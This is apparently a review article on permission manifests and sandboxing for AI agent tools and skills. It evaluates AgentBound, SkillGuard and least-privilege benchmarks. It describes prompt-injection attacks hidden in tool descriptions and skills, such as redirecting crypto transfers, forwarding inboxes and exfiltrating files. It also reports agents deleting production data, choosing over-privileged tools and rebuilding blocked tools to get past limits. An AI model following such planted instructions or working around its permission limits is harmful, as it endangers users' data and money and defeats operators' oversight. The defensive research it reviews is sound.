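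Other parts of the vocabulary are not fully implemented. Bühler and colleagues built detailed controls only for files, environment variables and the network. Access to a camera or microphone is all or nothing, and they suggest that finer control over devices, location, the clipboard and notifications would need a separate trusted program.

A container on the user's laptop also can't confine remote servers, which make up about half of the official registry. AgentBox doesn't cover tools built into the agent, such as a coding agent's shell.

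### Generating manifests for existing servers

Existing servers don't come with an AgentManifest, so Bühler and colleagues built AgentManifestGen to generate them. A language model reads a server's code and documentation and drafts five manifests, with a reason for each capability. A second model checks the drafts against the code and merges them.

The researchers ran the generator on 296 popular servers, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's, for a total of $99.25 in model fees. With their own vocabulary, 83% of the manifests listed outgoing network access, 80% reading environment variables, 74% reading files and 49% writing them. With Android's, a few servers appeared to need text messages or a camera. Those servers turned out to be sending commands to a phone connected to the computer, which counts as running system commands in AgentManifest.

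Bühler and colleagues conclude that their vocabulary is complete. Completeness is fairly easy to achieve when a vocabulary includes a term for running system commands, because that term covers almost anything a program might do.

The 80.9% accuracy reported in the paper's abstract comes from 21 developer verdicts, 17 of them favorable. The researchers posted generated manifests to 96 of the projects and asked the developers to check them. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it, and the rest, about three-quarters, never answered. With so few verdicts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%, even if the developers who replied were typical.

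The objections were mostly that the manifests declared more permissions than the servers needed. One developer pointed out that a server needed only a few particular environment variables, not all of them, which AgentBound's dialog is meant to resolve. Another said the server only called APIs and didn't need to read files.

No developer reported a missing capability, so Bühler and colleagues put the generator's recall (the share of needed capabilities it found) at 100%. A closer check gave a different answer. Two of the researchers read the code of 48 of the same 96 servers, spending about 20 minutes on each, and wrote manifests by hand. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 entries, or 96.4%, where each entry records whether one server needs one capability. (The comparison used 17 capabilities instead of 18, perhaps because it treated writing and deleting files as one.)

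That percentage makes the generator look more accurate than it is, because most entries are "no" in both versions. The generated manifests list about four capabilities each, so a generator that left every manifest blank would score roughly 75%. The number of manifests that matched exactly is more useful to an operator, and it was only 28 of 48.

Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were omissions. Given how the mismatches were spread across servers, between 14 and 20 of the 48 manifests must have lacked a capability the human reader thought the server needed. The paper reports a recall of 0.96 for this comparison, but with 23 omissions, that would require about twelve capabilities per server. At four per server, recall would be closer to 0.88. The generator is good for producing a first draft, but somebody still needs to check the draft for gaps.

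### What an omission does

Suppose a weather server reads its API key from an environment variable, and the generator leaves that capability out of the manifest. Under AgentBox, the server starts without the key and its first request fails. The developer sees the error and adds the missing line. If the omission affects a rarely used feature, the error won't appear until someone needs that feature, which may take months.

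If the same manifest is only a hint that nothing enforces, the server reads the key and works perfectly. A user who checks the manifest concludes that the server handles no credentials, and might install it on a machine where they would otherwise have been more careful. No error ever corrects this impression, whereas under default denial the same omission causes a fault that someone will fix.

The generator also added six capabilities that the human readers thought unnecessary. Enforcement would not reveal these errors, because an extra capability breaks nothing. Pandey and colleagues note that declaring too much was the main error found in studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills, but among agent skills that declare anything, they found that more understate what the skill can do than overstate it.

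### AgentBound against malicious servers

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that steals the user's SSH key, a private key for logging in to other machines. Without a container, the theft succeeded. With the network blocked, the server read the key but couldn't send it. With its file access restricted as well, it couldn't read the key.

They then tested AgentBox on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks in eight cases, failed in five, and stopped some of the attacks in the last, a server that combined several. One of the servers it stopped claims to use Google Maps, and its code appears to contact maps.googleapis.com. When the code runs, itasssembles a different address from character codes, which a person skimming it could easily miss. AgentBox blocked the connection because the only approved host was Google's.

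One of the failures involved a server for telling the time. Its tool description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers through a "privacy proxy". When the user later made a transfer with a legitimate wallet server, the model filled in the attacker's address, and the wallet server made a call that it was permitted to make. Another server had a flaw that let an attacker alter its database queries. AgentBox had to allow the database connection because the server couldn't work without it.

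These results show that the container works, but they probably overstate how well AgentBound would handle a dishonest vendor. The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the servers and generated the other four from the original, harmless versions. In each case, an honest manifest limited a malicious server. A malicious vendor who also writes the manifest could request the access the attack needs and hope the user approves it.

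The protection adds delays that a user wouldn't notice next to the time a language model takes to respond. Containers added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's start-up time. After that, reading or writing a file, reading an environment variable or fetching a page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux.

### Why a skill needs different controls

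An MCP server is a separate program, so an operator can put it in a container. A skill is mostly text that the model reads, and the skill acts through the agent's own tools. Pan and colleagues therefore argue that a permission system for skills has to control what enters the model's context (the text the model works from) as well as what the agent does. A rule about tool calls may miss an instruction that changes the agent's later decisions, and marking text as untrusted doesn't stop the agent from deleting a file.

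SkillGuard's vocabulary covers 21 kinds of protected object in eight groups. Several groups, such as storage, network and hardware, resemble AgentBound's. The "agent ecosystem" group covers loading outside text into the context, calling other tools, passing work to another agent and changing the agent's own permission settings. As on Android, each permission has a protection level, such as "normal" or "dangerous".

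A manifest for the release-notes skill from the previous section might look like this in SkillGuard's format:

```json
{
  "permissions": [
    { "capability": "commit.read", "effect": "allow" },
    { "capability": "file.read", "effect": "allow",
      "constraints": { "workspace_only": true } },
    { "capability": "file.write", "effect": "confirm",
      "constraints": { "workspace_only": true } },
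    { "capability": "shell.execute", "effect": "allow" }
  ]
}
```

The skill can read the project's history and files, but it must ask before writing and stay within the project folder. SkillGuard checks each tool call against these entries just before the agent makes it. It uses hooks, which are points where the agent's application lets an outside program intervene.

Shell commands need a further check. SkillGuard gives the command, and any script it would run, to a small second agent that lists the permissions they need. If the skill's instructions tell the agent to upload the notes with `curl`, the second agent should report that this needs `web.post`. The manifest doesn't list that permission, so SkillGuard would then block the command. With the ordinary `allowed-tools` field, the agent could still run it.

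SkillGuard is a weaker barrier than a container. AgentBox blocks a forbidden connection however the code disguises it, whereas SkillGuard depends on a language model reading a script correctly before the script runs. SkillGuard blocks the command if the analysis fails outright, but if the analysis finishes and misses a line, the script presumably runs with all the session's access.

### What SkillGuard's vocabulary covers

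To test the vocabulary, Pan and colleagues took 1,260 skills from a large marketplace, half of them popular and half chosen at random. Two of the researchers marked every instruction to act on a particular resource, such as a file or a website. They found at least one in 784 skills and left the other 476 out of the analysis. The vocabulary had an entry for 1,407 of the 1,408 objects they recorded.

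By that figure, authors would rarely lack a term for what their skill touches, but the terms may be too imprecise to be useful, since "file" alone accounted for a quarter of the objects. The analysis is also based on what the skill's text explicitly tells the agent to do, and the agent may need other access to do the job.

Only two of the 1,408 objects concerned loading material into the context, although control over context is one of the main reasons Pan and colleagues give for building SkillGuard. Their attack tests compare the whole system against having no protection, so the tests don't measure how much the context controls contribute.

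### SkillGuard against malicious instructions

Pan and colleagues used a public set of attacks from *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), which hides harmful instructions in 23 otherwise legitimate skills. "Obvious" attacks are ones an agent should never carry out. One example is a line about data security in a Python skill, with instructions for the agent to encrypt the user's documents, send the passwords to an outside server and delete the originals.

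"Contextual" attacks use instructions that could be legitimate in other circumstances. For example, a presentation skill tells the agent to back up each file to a central server. The agent should comply if the company has approved that server, but otherwise the backup is data theft. The wording is the same in both cases, so scanning the skill's text can't distinguish them. Schmotz and colleagues tested these attacks by giving agents a company policy that either approved or prohibited the action.

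To test SkillGuard, two of the researchers wrote manifests from the clean versions of the skills. They then ran 50 contextual and 50 obvious attacks on each of three agents, with and without SkillGuard. Each cell below gives the result without SkillGuard first, then the result with it. The last column counts the legitimate tasks that agents completed during the contextual attacks.

| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
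|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard reduced successful contextual attacks by about 40% and successful obvious attacks by half, but more than half of the contextual attacks on Gemini CLI still worked. Claude Code had little room to improve because its attack success rate was already low. Pan and colleagues attribute that low rate partly to caution and partly to Claude Code's failure to finish complicated tasks, including those set by the attacker.

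All three models are small and inexpensive, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents available in late 2026.

Pan and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on the protection, because the tests automatically approved every request that a manifest had declared, and a real user might refuse some. However, few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. The tests also favored the defense by using honest manifests, as if the attacker had tampered with a skill but left its manifest alone, whereas an attacker who publishes a skill can write both.

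All of the lost tasks came from Codex, whose success rate fell from 97.6% to 78.0%. Pan and colleagues suggest that SkillGuard may have blocked legitimate steps that the manifests didn't list. The people who wrote those manifests had read the skills, could run them and agreed closely with each other, so an ordinary author would probably leave out at least as much. (An agent's needs also vary with the task.)

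SkillGuard adds much more overhead than AgentBound, because some of its checks use a language model. The agents processed 24.7% more text on average. Codex took 365 seconds per run instead of 190, partly because it tends to make a new plan after a refusal. Claude Code tends to stop when SkillGuard refuses something, and its average time fell from 338 seconds to 193.

### A program or a session

AgentBound restricts programs, so its container applies the same limits to the file server whether the user, a skill or a hostile web page prompted the call. If two skills use that server, AgentBound can't let one write files while blocking the other.

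SkillGuard restricts what the agent does in a session after it loads a skill, including through non-MCP tools. However, it checks actions against one list for the whole session, so a skill that declares no network access could apparently use the access that another loaded skill declared.

The two systems would complement each other fairly well. SkillGuard could control whether the agent may call the file server, and AgentBox could limit which files the server opens. Neither team tested them together.

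### Harm within granted access

The attacks that got past SkillGuard resemble those that got past AgentBound. In one test, a skill for sending email contained an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding uses the same permissions as sending, which the manifest had to include. In another, a skill for editing documents contained an instruction to replace politically sensitive words. This uses the same read and write access as an honest edit, and the harm is entirely in what the agent writes.

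Bühler and colleagues call this limit the "semantic gap". *AC4A* (2026), which describes another permission system for agents, states that access control can keep an agent's actions within its permissions but can't ensure that the agent takes the correct action. In terms of the five sets, the result can still be a disaster even when U lies entirely within G.

Agents can do damage without an attacker. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a live database at the software company Replit during a freeze on code changes. It had access to the database, and empty inputs had confused it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season.

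Narrower grants would prevent some of these accidents. If the coding agent's task didn't require deleting anything, a read-only login would have protected the database. In that case G was larger than N, and least privilege is the right remedy. The email skill is different because its job is to send messages, so removing that permission would stop the attack but also make the skill useless.

Pan and colleagues propose limiting network permissions to particular sites. This would help when a skill needs the network for one service and an attacker tells it to upload files to another. It wouldn't stop the forwarded emails, which go through the same email service as legitimate ones and differ only in the recipient. A rule could restrict recipients too, but then the user would have to list everyone they might want to write to.

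*Bounded Agents* (2026) tries to close part of the gap by checking the sequence of actions in a session as well as each request. A sequence rule could let an agent read private files and contact websites, but stop it from doing one after the other. In tests on public benchmarks, attempts to steal data failed, while agents' performance on ordinary tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points on average. Sequence rules help less when a single permitted action does the damage.

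Checking each call in more detail also has limits. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested systems that authorize individual tool calls and found that they can't detect sensitive content in an ordinary argument to an approved destination. Strict limits on arguments also blocked some legitimate variations.

The documentation agent would have the same problem even if its user granted exactly what the task needs. A hidden instruction could make it write a README with directions to install a malicious package. AgentBox would allow this because the agent is supposed to write the README, and the user would have to read the file to discover the problem.

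## Whether an agent's needs can be stated in advance

AgentBound and SkillGuard rely on a list that somebody writes before the software runs. An author can usually set useful outer limits for an agent in advance but can rarely list its exact needs, because they change from task to task. One powerful entry, such as a shell, can also make the rest of the list irrelevant.

The usual standard for such a list is least privilege. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle in 1975: every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also wanted access decisions to start from no access. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which quotes both passages, points out that coding agents usually inherit the files, credentials and network access of whoever runs them instead.

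Anyone who writes a manifest to this standard assumes that there is a smallest set of permissions the agent needs, and that they know what it is before the agent runs.

### Two smallest sets for the same task

Suppose an agent has to list tomorrow's meetings, and the calendar service offers only two permissions:

- `calendar` allows reading and changing meetings.
- `office.readonly` allows reading meetings, email and files.

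Either `calendar` or `office.readonly` is enough for the task, but `calendar` also lets the agent change meetings, and `office.readonly` also lets it read email. Neither permission contains the other, so the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which to grant. Someone worried about leaks would choose `calendar`, and someone worried about deleted meetings would choose `office.readonly`.

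Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often a task has more than one minimal grant of real permissions. Microsoft and Google both publish tables of the operations each permission authorizes. Let M(s) be the set of operations that permission s authorizes. A grant F of one or more permissions then authorizes A(F), the union of M(s) for every s in F. The grant is sufficient for a task if A(F) includes every operation in the task. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant authorizes only part of A(F). Xu listed the minimal grants for several thousand tasks and counted the tasks that had more than one.

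For Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's online services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had at least two minimal grants. The rate depends on whether the software acts for a work account, for a personal account or on its own behalf, and the 33.3% figure comes from only 24 tasks. For Google, the rate was 3.2% of 2,822 tasks, probably because Google's permissions are narrower. Xu built the tasks from the tables' groupings of operations, so the percentages describe the two companies' permissions, not how often working agents run into the problem.

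One of the Google cases resembles the calendar example. To read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use `bigquery`, which authorizes 286 operations in 10 services, or `cloud-platform.read-only`, which authorizes 565 in 27. But `bigquery` lets the agent change more. Xu counts 144 operations that change something, against 61 for the other permission. (Xu infers this from the type of web request, which may be why a read-only permission has any.)

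Minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how much they authorize. One minimal grant for editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel authorizes 6 operations and another authorizes 265, and a vendor could truthfully describe either as minimal. Microsoft's four-level privilege scale doesn't always distinguish between such grants. For one administrative task, it puts both minimal permissions at the top level, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11.

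This is probably a smaller problem for manifests than the Microsoft figures suggest. A service's owner can remove a tie by adding a permission that covers only the overlap, such as a `calendar.readonly` in the example above. Until then, a manifest could list the alternatives and let the operator choose. Xu similarly recommends showing them to whoever approves the grant. The manifest would need a format that can express "one of these two", which a flat list like Android's cannot.

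Agents also create alternatives that Xu's method leaves out, because the method holds the operations fixed. The documentation agent could look up a library on its website, which requires network access, or read the library's code on the laptop, which requires access to another folder. The agent's needs then depend on a choice the model makes at run time.

### One agent, several tasks

Even if every task had a single smallest set, an agent that does several tasks needs all of those sets at one time or another. Suppose the user of the documentation agent also asks it to summarize the repository's open issues and to fix a failing build:

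| Access | Write the README | Summarize issues | Fix the build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source folder | Yes | | Yes |
| Write the README | Yes | | |
| Write source files | | | Yes |
| Contact the documentation site | Yes | | |
| Contact GitHub | | Yes | |
| Use the GitHub login | | Yes | |
| Run the tests | | | Yes |
| Contact a package archive | | | Yes |
| **Entries needed** | **3** | **2** | **4** |

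A manifest that covers all three tasks has to list the union of their needs, which is eight entries. Five of these are unnecessary when the agent writes the README, six when it summarizes issues and four when it fixes the build. The union is larger than any single task's set unless one task needs everything the others do, and adding a task can never shrink it. The vendor of a general-purpose agent doesn't know the full list of tasks.

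The agent could carry out a hidden instruction to rewrite source files when it had all eight entries, but not when it had only the two for summarizing issues.

Parkinson and colleagues give a real version of this example in their proposal for expandable privileges. If a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token that covers whole repositories, the assistant gets about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can open, and 16 of them can write. Summarizing the issues in one repository takes two read-only tools.

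*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines over-privilege relative to the user's task. A sensitive action is over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorize it, or if the agent could complete the request without it. In one example, a skill for analyzing repositories collects details of the user's computer and sends its report to an outside address. With the same skill manifest, both actions are fine if the user asked for them but over-privileged if the user only wanted a local summary of risky code changes.

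SkillScope looks for actions that don't seem to fit a skill's stated purpose, generates requests that a user might make, and reruns the skill with each suspect action removed. Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, 6,590 (9.6%) had at least one over-privileged action for at least one generated request. This is a share of skills, so it doesn't show how often over-privileged actions happen in use. The method could miss actions that suit a skill's general purpose but not the current request, because it first excludes any action that matches the skill's description.

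The researchers then rewrote some of the skills so that the flagged actions run only when the request requires them. This cut over-privileged actions by 89%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task they tested.

### Agents that choose or write their own permissions

If one fixed list of permissions is too broad, a model could write a new one for each task. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 command-line tasks. Each model read the task, looked at the environment, and wrote a policy stating which files the agent could read, write or execute.

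Leading models often wrote policies that omitted access the task required and also granted access it didn't, so making the policies uniformly stricter or looser wouldn't fix them. Giving a model more time to reason mostly made it more consistent in the kind of mistake it already made. Models did better when they first simulated the task to find everything they might need and then reviewed each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict.

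Agents face the same problem when they hand part of a job to another agent. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) reports that one mid-sized open model set file permissions with a precision of only 35.4% when delegating, so most of the file access it granted was unnecessary. Training it on examples built from agent skills raised the figure to 59.5%. Skills helped because they describe which tools and files each step requires, whereas a log of a successful run shows only what the agent opened. This is mildly encouraging for skill manifests, because a well-written skill may already contain much of the information a manifest requires.

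Other benchmarks test whether agents with more access than they need avoid using the excess. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job. In one scenario, the agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database.

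Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool before trying every ordinary one in over 30% of scenarios. The worst, Qwen3-8B, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. These figures don't measure how often an agent chooses a powerful tool first, because they cover up to five turns and the researchers made the ordinary tools fail temporarily. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios. It switched to a powerful tool in 13 more scenarios after trying one ordinary tool, and in another 35 after trying two.

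*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found higher failure rates in ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models failed 35.5% to 52.7% of the time when choosing a skill, and 45.2% to 66.6% when choosing tools to carry one out. The tool scoring is rather strict, since any tool outside the reference set counts as excess, however harmless, and the failures include cases where the model gave no usable answer. The prompts also never mentioned least privilege.

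Models do much better when asked directly to choose the grant with the least extra authority. Xu gave six frontier models this task with lists of sufficient grants, and they picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. They were worse at choosing among the minimal grants. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as safe on all four of Xu's risk measures and safer on at least one. Xu notes that the two earlier benchmarks can't detect this mistake because they avoid ties by design.

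A manifest might therefore help the agent as well as the user. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models, labelling each tool with its type of access and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, though on most models they mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool. Combining the labels with an instruction to follow least privilege worked better, in the best case raising the share of scenarios that a model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. The labels would have to come from someone the operator trusts, and the agent could still ignore them.

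### When one entry covers most of the others

Some entries are far more powerful than others, which the counts in the table of three tasks don't show. An agent with a shell can read a file with `cat`, contact a host with `curl` and print environment variables with `printenv`. On an unprotected laptop, a manifest whose only entry is "run shell commands" covers almost everything the user's account can do. A browser already logged in to the user's accounts is similarly powerful, because an agent can use it to send email, delete files and change account settings.

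Two manifest entries that each look harmless can also combine to give an agent the equivalent of shell access. For example, an agent that can write source files and run the tests can put any code it likes into a test and then run it.

Some coding agents let users limit shell access by command. A sample configuration in course slides from UT Austin allows commands that start with `git log` or `rg`, a text-search program, and denies `sudo`, which runs commands as an administrator. How much such a rule allows depends on what the named program can do. For example, `rg` has an option that runs another program on every file it searches, so the `rg` rule could allow much more than searching unless the agent also checks the options.

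Agents can often get the same result in another way. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, cite an external test of Claude Code's auto mode in which 36.8% of actions fell outside what its classifier checks. They point out that an agent can sometimes make a change by editing a file when a permission check would have blocked the equivalent command.

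These problems are much less serious if the shell runs inside a container or sandbox. A manifest for an agent with a shell should therefore list the folders, hosts and credentials that the shell can reach, as Docker's sandbox kits do, because readers learn very little from the names of the agent's tools. According to the UT Austin slides, OpenAI's Codex similarly has one setting for what the agent can touch and another for when it has to ask.

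### An upper limit with a narrower grant for each task

A manifest can set an upper limit for all tasks rather than match the needs of each one, while the user or a program chooses a smaller grant for the task at hand. AgentBound already does part of this by narrowing general entries to particular folders and hosts at run time. A per-task grant can also leave out whole entries, such as the GitHub login when the agent is only writing a README.

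Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested permission limits on 600 invented office tasks with 15 possible permissions. Compared with granting every permission, a fixed limit for each department reduced risk-weighted access by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that predicted each task's needs from its description increased the reduction to 84.4%.

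The small model withheld necessary access in 21% of the 100 test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but it granted unnecessary access in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model at comparable settings. Noyan had decided in advance that a system ready for real use should withhold necessary access in fewer than 10% of tasks, and neither model met that threshold. Per-task grants remove a lot of unnecessary access, but a user would still have to step in fairly often.

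OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access to an online account, might let an agent make bank transfers in general. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes a narrower grant that authorizes only what the user's request implies, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob. But the request isn't always enough to determine the grant. If the user tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, nobody can know which permissions the agent needs until it has opened the file. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which tests PAuth, expects the system to stop and ask the user in such cases. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that an attacker who manipulates the request could obtain a broader grant than the user intended.

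Optional entries help when a manifest's author can foresee a need but can't tell whether it will arise. In an example from *Lingering Authority* (2026), an agent changes a timeout setting in one source file and may have to update a second file to match. The task's list of permissions marks the second file as available on demand. The agent can request access when it reaches that step, and loses access afterward. It can't obtain an unlisted file, such as a set of packaging notes, however plausible its reason. Chrome's optional permissions work similarly, but they don't expire when a piece of work is finished.

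Granting access one step at a time could in theory give an agent more access than the whole task needs, but this seems to be rare on Google's services. In Xu's test of 23,448 artificial workflows, a program that always chose the narrowest permission available for the next step ended up with the smallest possible grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

### Removing entries to see what breaks

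A manifest author who isn't sure whether an agent needs an entry can remove the entry and run the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for rule files, the instructions that coding agents read when they start work in a repository. A language model first turns the instructions into a list of permissions. Aletheia then runs the task with the full list, and once more for each permission with only that permission removed.

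A permission is unnecessary for the task if the agent's work passes the same tests with and without it, and removing it actually reduces the agent's access. The second condition matters because permissions overlap. If the agent may read a whole folder, removing its separate permission to read one file in that folder changes nothing, so a successful run doesn't show whether the task requires access to that file.

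In the researchers' main example, the user asks the agent to rename a function, and a malicious rule adds an instruction to upload an archive to an outside server first. With the server blocked, the agent can still rename the function and pass the tests, so the task didn't need the connection. Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the evaluation and only 3 of 85 harmless ones. Each file took an average of 44 seconds and cost an average of 22 cents. But every run used the same renaming task, which needs very little access, so unnecessary permissions were easy to spot. Tasks that need the network would be a harder test.

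The method also can't produce a minimal list by itself. Suppose the list includes two editing tools, either of which could rename the function. Removing either one leaves the other, so Aletheia reports both as unnecessary, even though the agent needs one of them. This is the same kind of tie as between the two calendar permissions. A failed run doesn't prove that a permission is necessary either, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan.

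For a manifest that covers several tasks, the author could drop an entry only if every task succeeds without it. Testing the eight entries in the table against all three tasks would take 27 runs, nine per task, plus repeats to allow for chance. That is feasible, but a fourth task might need an entry that the first three did not.

### Agents under limits that ignore the task

The opposite approach is to set limits without considering the task, then measure how well agents perform. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) built Boundary-Bench to do this in *Permission Denied*. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction. At the strictest level, the agents had an ordinary user account, couldn't change system files and could contact only 205 approved domains. They deliberately didn't add domains that particular tasks would need.

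At the strictest level of restriction, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 (Claude Sonnet 5), and the cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Seven of the tasks were impossible under the restrictions. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, a fairly modest loss for limits that were not tailored to the task.

Most of that loss came from tasks that could have been identified beforehand. The benchmark's own sample solutions still worked under the restrictions for 50 of the 82 tasks, and on those the success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. The researchers had to write new solutions for the other 32, where the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Someone with a worked solution to a task can therefore predict fairly well whether a set of limits will hinder an agent, even though the agent may solve the task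 differently.

The agents rarely gave up when they hit a restriction. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from agents rebuilding blocked tools from source code or finding substitute data. This persistence makes tight limits more practical, but blocking one source of a program may not stop an agent from getting it elsewhere.

Boundary-Bench's strictest level is a long way from least privilege. It restricted what agents could change but let them read every file their account could open. Boundary-Bench measured only how much the limits hindered the agents, not how much harm they prevented. The agents were not told the limits and discovered them through error messages. A list of the permissions the operator had granted might have saved them some effort, though Boundary-Bench didn't test this.

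## Whether declarations are true, and who can check

An author may declare a program's needs inaccurately even when they know them, and a user reading the declaration usually can't tell. Researchers who compared declarations with code found mismatches in 9% to 80% of agent skills, depending largely on what they counted. Registries, outside testers and operators can also check, but each sees only part of what the software does.

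### What makes a declaration true

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal test for whether a tool's description matches its code. The tool's function F must be exactly the one described, so F(claimed) = F(actual). The description must also cover all of the tool's effects E on its surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere, so E(actual) ⊆ E(claimed). If either condition fails, the description is inconsistent with the code.

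The two conditions differ in strictness. The job has to match exactly, but the description may mention effects that never happen.

A manifest lists access rather than jobs, so the second condition matters more for it. A manifest is true in this sense if no run of the software uses undeclared access, so U always stays within D. Over-declaration doesn't make it false, so a vendor could make any manifest true by listing every capability, but nobody would learn anything from it. Someone checking a manifest therefore has to look for excess as well as omissions.

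Shi and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of inconsistency, which they illustrate with a tool for searching files:

| Kind | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage too |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
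| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Undisclosed resource use | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first |
| Undisclosed change | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder to every user of the computer |
| Undisclosed data transfer | "Search local files by name" | Uploads the search terms |

### How often MCP descriptions match the code

Shi and colleagues applied this test to 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. Their checker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93%. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to compare, the rate was 11.2%. Of the servers, 35% had at least one flagged tool, but 183 servers accounted for 60% of the flagged tools.

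Most of these cases had little to do with access. The most common fault, in 35% of them, was that the description listed a feature the code lacked, which may waste an agent's time but gives the tool no extra access. Undisclosed effects were the main fault in about a quarter of the cases, or roughly 2.8% of the tools with descriptions. Some undeclared functions also involve access, so the share relevant to a manifest is probably somewhat higher.

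Some cases were serious. One tool was described as converting PDFs on the user's computer, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Another, described as echoing a message, added a secret key to its reply. A trading tool was supposed to ask for the user's approval before submitting an order, according to its description, but it submitted the order directly.

The checker gives a language model each tool's description and code, including helper functions up to three calls deep. It prompts the model once to judge whether the description and code are consistent, and again to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, it uses a third prompt to decide. In a test on real tools, the first prompt alone missed more than half of the inconsistencies, while about a fifth of the second prompt's flags were wrong. Because the answers depend on the wording, there is good reason to distrust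 any checker that prompts a model only once.

With all three prompts, the checker's precision (the share of flags that were correct) was 96.0% and its recall (the share of inconsistencies found) was 97.5%. But half of the 400 tools in this test were flagged, whereas the checker flagged only 11% of all the tools with descriptions. Reviewers found inconsistencies in 5 of the 200 unflagged tools. If that rate holds for all 15,123 unflagged tools, the checker missed about 380, its recall was nearer 83%, and the true rate of inconsistency is near 13%. These estimates are rough because they are based on only five misses.

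### How accurate skill declarations are

Few agent skills list any tools, and the lists are often wrong. Of the 770 lists that Pandey and colleagues found, 457 (59%) understated what the skill could do and 304 (39%) overstated it, including 157 that did both. The other 166 (22%) matched the skill's files. Skill authors tended to leave out shell and network access and to list file reading unnecessarily.

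Of the two marketplaces in the study, ClawHub had the higher share of skills with tool declarations, at 17.7% against 9.9% on skillsmp. But 88% of ClawHub's declarations understated the skill's capabilities, compared with 31% on skillsmp. The comparison is weak evidence about either one's policies, because the researchers sampled the marketplaces differently and a few publishers supplied many of the skills.

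Three of the five authors work at Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner that produced these results. The company hasn't released its prompts, scoring rules or scan reports, and nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner. The paper discloses all of this, but other researchers can't reproduce the 59%. The figure also depends on reading allowed-tools as a description of the skill, although the field only removes permission prompts.

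Three other studies give very different rates. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) used code analysis and a language model to check a whole registry. In *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed every skill in the sample. Human reviewers also labeled the skills in *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

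| Study | What counts as the declaration | What counts as a fault | Share of skills with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The metadata | Any difference, in either direction, across 29 capabilities | 80.0% of 49,943 |
| Pandey and colleagues | The list of pre-approved tools | A capability missing from the list | 59% of the 770 with a list |
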